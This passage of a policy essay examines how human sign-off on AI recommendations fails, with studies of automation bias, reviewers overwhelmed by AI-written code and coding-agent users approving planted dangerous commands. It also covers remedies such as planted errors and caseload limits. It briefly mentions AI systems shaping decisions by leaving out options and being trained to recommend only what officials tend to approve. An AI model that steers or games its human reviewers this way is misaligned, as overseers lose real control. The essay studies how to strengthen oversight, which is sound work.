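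*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers keep the right to sign off. For example, an official might choose freely among three penalties that software proposes for a café, but the software has already excluded a warning by not mentioning it.

Some of that authority may belong to the company that supplies the software. Park compared versions of one AI model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. An agency can rewrite the system's instructions but cannot undo this training.

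### How often do reviewers follow wrong advice?

Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies made matters worse, because promising a human check helped governments justify using faulty algorithms.

Researchers usually study this problem as *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The experimenters had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists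 gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7% in the other cases. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

Other recent experiments found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted readings, they changed their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the side the AI system's estimate was on. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these readings and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of all assisted readings. Some of the 560 readings came with correct advice, so the rate when the advice was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

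Human review also fails when people find the same cases difficult as the machine does, however independently they work. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The readers ended up agreeing with it in 93 of those, but in 81 of the 93 the reader had also been wrong without the system. The reader had given up a correct diagnosis in only 12.

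The trial also illustrates what an institution may lose by keeping AI out. With the system's help, readers corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 readings and became less accurate in 32.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook problems that a system's advice leaves out, which may be a more common danger for someone reviewing many recommendations.

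Some of the variation probably comes from who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews earlier research and counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. But the radiologists were also experts doing familiar work, so expertise doesn't guarantee that people will avoid automation bias.

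These percentages measure different things and shouldn't be averaged. Reviewers don't accept everything, so a sign-off rule can preserve some human control, but a legislator who requires a signature cannot assume that the signer will catch most of the machine's errors. Most of these experiments also covered a limited number of readings, whereas officials may approve recommendations for years.

### Twice the code, with fewer comments

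*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company over 28 months. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before someone merges them. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

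By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The company's total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
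| With an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The percentages also understate the change, because for every 100 pull requests before the mandate there were later about 310. The number that no human reviewed therefore rose from roughly 11 to 99, although people also reviewed more code in total than before.

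An approval without comment does not prove that nobody looked at the code, since a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written were no less likely than others to get a human review, when they compared work by the same author in the same month. Those pull requests attracted about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. So developers did not simply approve AI-written code without checking it. The company had too much code for its reviewers, whether people or AI had written it.

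Quality did not obviously suffer either. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it declined by six percentage points, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. A manager could reasonably doubt that the missing reviews had been useful.

The study cannot settle the issue she raises. Merging is weak evidence of quality when the review before it has become more lenient, and counts of reversals miss security flaws, breakdowns, and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues therefore conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The exact effect of AI on output is also uncertain, because they studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers chose when to start using the tools. Their more cautious estimate of the gain is 1.46 times.

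They did not measure whether the engineers still understood their own product, which matters most if review is supposed to keep people in control. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code anymore. If reviewers lose these skills, checking takes them more effort, and on Aghion and Tirole's model they will then check even less.

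### Clicking "allow"

Coding agents, AI systems that write programs and run commands on a developer's computer, often ask permission before they act. This is a clear example of a human in the loop, and companies can count how often developers approve or refuse.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because nearly all the commands may be safe. So Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

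Anthropic published these figures to promote an alternative, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, with nothing of their own at risk. People might look harder when the files are theirs, but some evidence suggests that many do not. Anthropic says 62% of users have either switched off permission requests or told the agent not to ask again about commands of a certain type. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that users had approved actions automatically in 80 of 290 reports of trouble with agents' use of files. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read the requests carefully, though that sample is too small to generalise from.

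Reading an approval request carefully may not help if the request gives too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found 31 reports of this problem. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

People who approve few actions by hand can also still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading routine requests so they could watch for trouble. But Anthropic found that its staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect fewer interventions if the agent had improved, but also if people had stopped paying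 attention.

Tenenbaum and Raffman don't discuss these users, but their account of vague projects fits them well. A developer wants to keep her computer safe. Reading one more request carefully is very unlikely to matter, and she would rather get on with her work. If she reasons this way every time, she ends up reading none of them. The self-torturer's problem can therefore arise under a sign-off rule even if the number of decisions involving AI stays the same.

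Anthropic responded by removing most of the approval requests. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have by default used the automated check instead of human approval, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This may well make users safer. But an institution where human sign-off is only a formality may soon lose that too, because anyone who can show that software checks better has a good argument for dropping the human.

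### Making the signature count

Limiting how many AI recommendations each official may approve also caps the total amount of delegation, though the exact limit would be arbitrary. If an agency's twelve officials may each approve at most 25 a day, the agency can issue at most 300 AI-assisted decisions a day.

The evidence for such limits is indirect. Anthropic's testers got worse as requests piled up, and the software company's reviewers did not write more comments when their workload doubled. But time pressure did not make the pathologists change correct answers more often. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say it is crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error, and they expect the answer to depend on the task. An agency would have to find its own number by testing its staff.

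The agency could require officials to record their own decision before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate the problem, because the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first and still abandoned 38 correct ones. The same source reports that explaining the machine's advice can make over-reliance worse, unless checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

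If an official has to work out every case herself before seeing the system's recommendation, the system saves the agency hardly any time. The agency could limit the extra work by hiding the recommendation until she has decided in only one case in ten, chosen at random. She would stay in practice, and the agency would learn how often she and the system disagree when neither can influence the other.

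**Published rates of disagreement.** Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates. A ministry that publishes a rate of zero should explain why. But low rates are hard to interpret. Officials will reject 2% of a system's recommendations if it is wrong in 2% of cases and they catch every mistake, but also if it is wrong in 10% of cases and they catch only a fifth of the mistakes. Aghion and Tirole add that subordinates may not propose their favourite projects if they expect the boss to reject them. Similarly, developers might train an AI system on past approvals until it recommends only what officials tend to accept.

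The agency could get a clearer answer by planting errors. It could slip 200 wrong recommendations a year into its officials' work, stop them before they took effect, and publish the share that officials caught. Anthropic's experiment used this method, and its result of 13.6% is far more informative than the 97% approval rate. The agency should decide in advance what it will do if the share is too low, such as cutting caseloads or suspending the system. Otherwise it could keep publishing low shares without acting on them. Green proposed a stricter rule, under which agencies would have to produce evidence that human oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

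Human review may work better when people are asked fewer, larger questions. Anthropic's users reject only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Many of those rejections may reflect taste more than caution, but people plainly engage with plans. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that requests about single commands, the most common kind, usually give the reviewer the least information. An official might do more good by approving the criteria for a thousand permit renewals than by signing each renewal, although she would miss anything specific to one applicant.

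**Tests of understanding.** Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work that depends on it stops until they can. The proposal is for AI companies, but an inspector could ask an official to explain last month's refusals in the same way. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That supports holding reviewers to account, though it doesn't show that these audits would work.

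### A reserved domain or a sign-off rule?

A reserved domain is easier to maintain in practice, as long as it covers preparing a decision as well as making it. If no AI system may recommend whether to close a business, an official has to read the file because she has no ready-made answer to sign. She can stay able to decide such cases without having to resist a recommendation that is usually right. It is also much easier for an inspector to check whether the agency has connected an AI system to its closure cases than to check how hard an official thought before clicking "approve".

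A domain that reserves only the last step for a human, as American nuclear weapons policy does, has all the weaknesses of a sign-off rule. Even a summary can shift real authority, because an official who reads only the software's summary of a file considers only the facts the software selected.

Reserving the whole decision for a human sacrifices accuracy where AI advice is good. A hospital that excluded the lung pathology system would have avoided 32 losses of accuracy in that trial but missed 477 corrections. For work like this, a sign-off rule is probably better, and the hospital should put some of what it gains into planted errors and protected reading time. The rule will need more of both as the system improves, because doctors who almost never find a mistake have less reason to look for one.

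The agency might have officials decide business closures themselves, so that it still has people who can judge them. For permit renewals, where applicants can appeal and mistakes are easy to fix, it might have officials sign off on the AI's decisions. If they then catch only one in seven of the errors planted in the renewals to test them, the agency should stop calling those human decisions.
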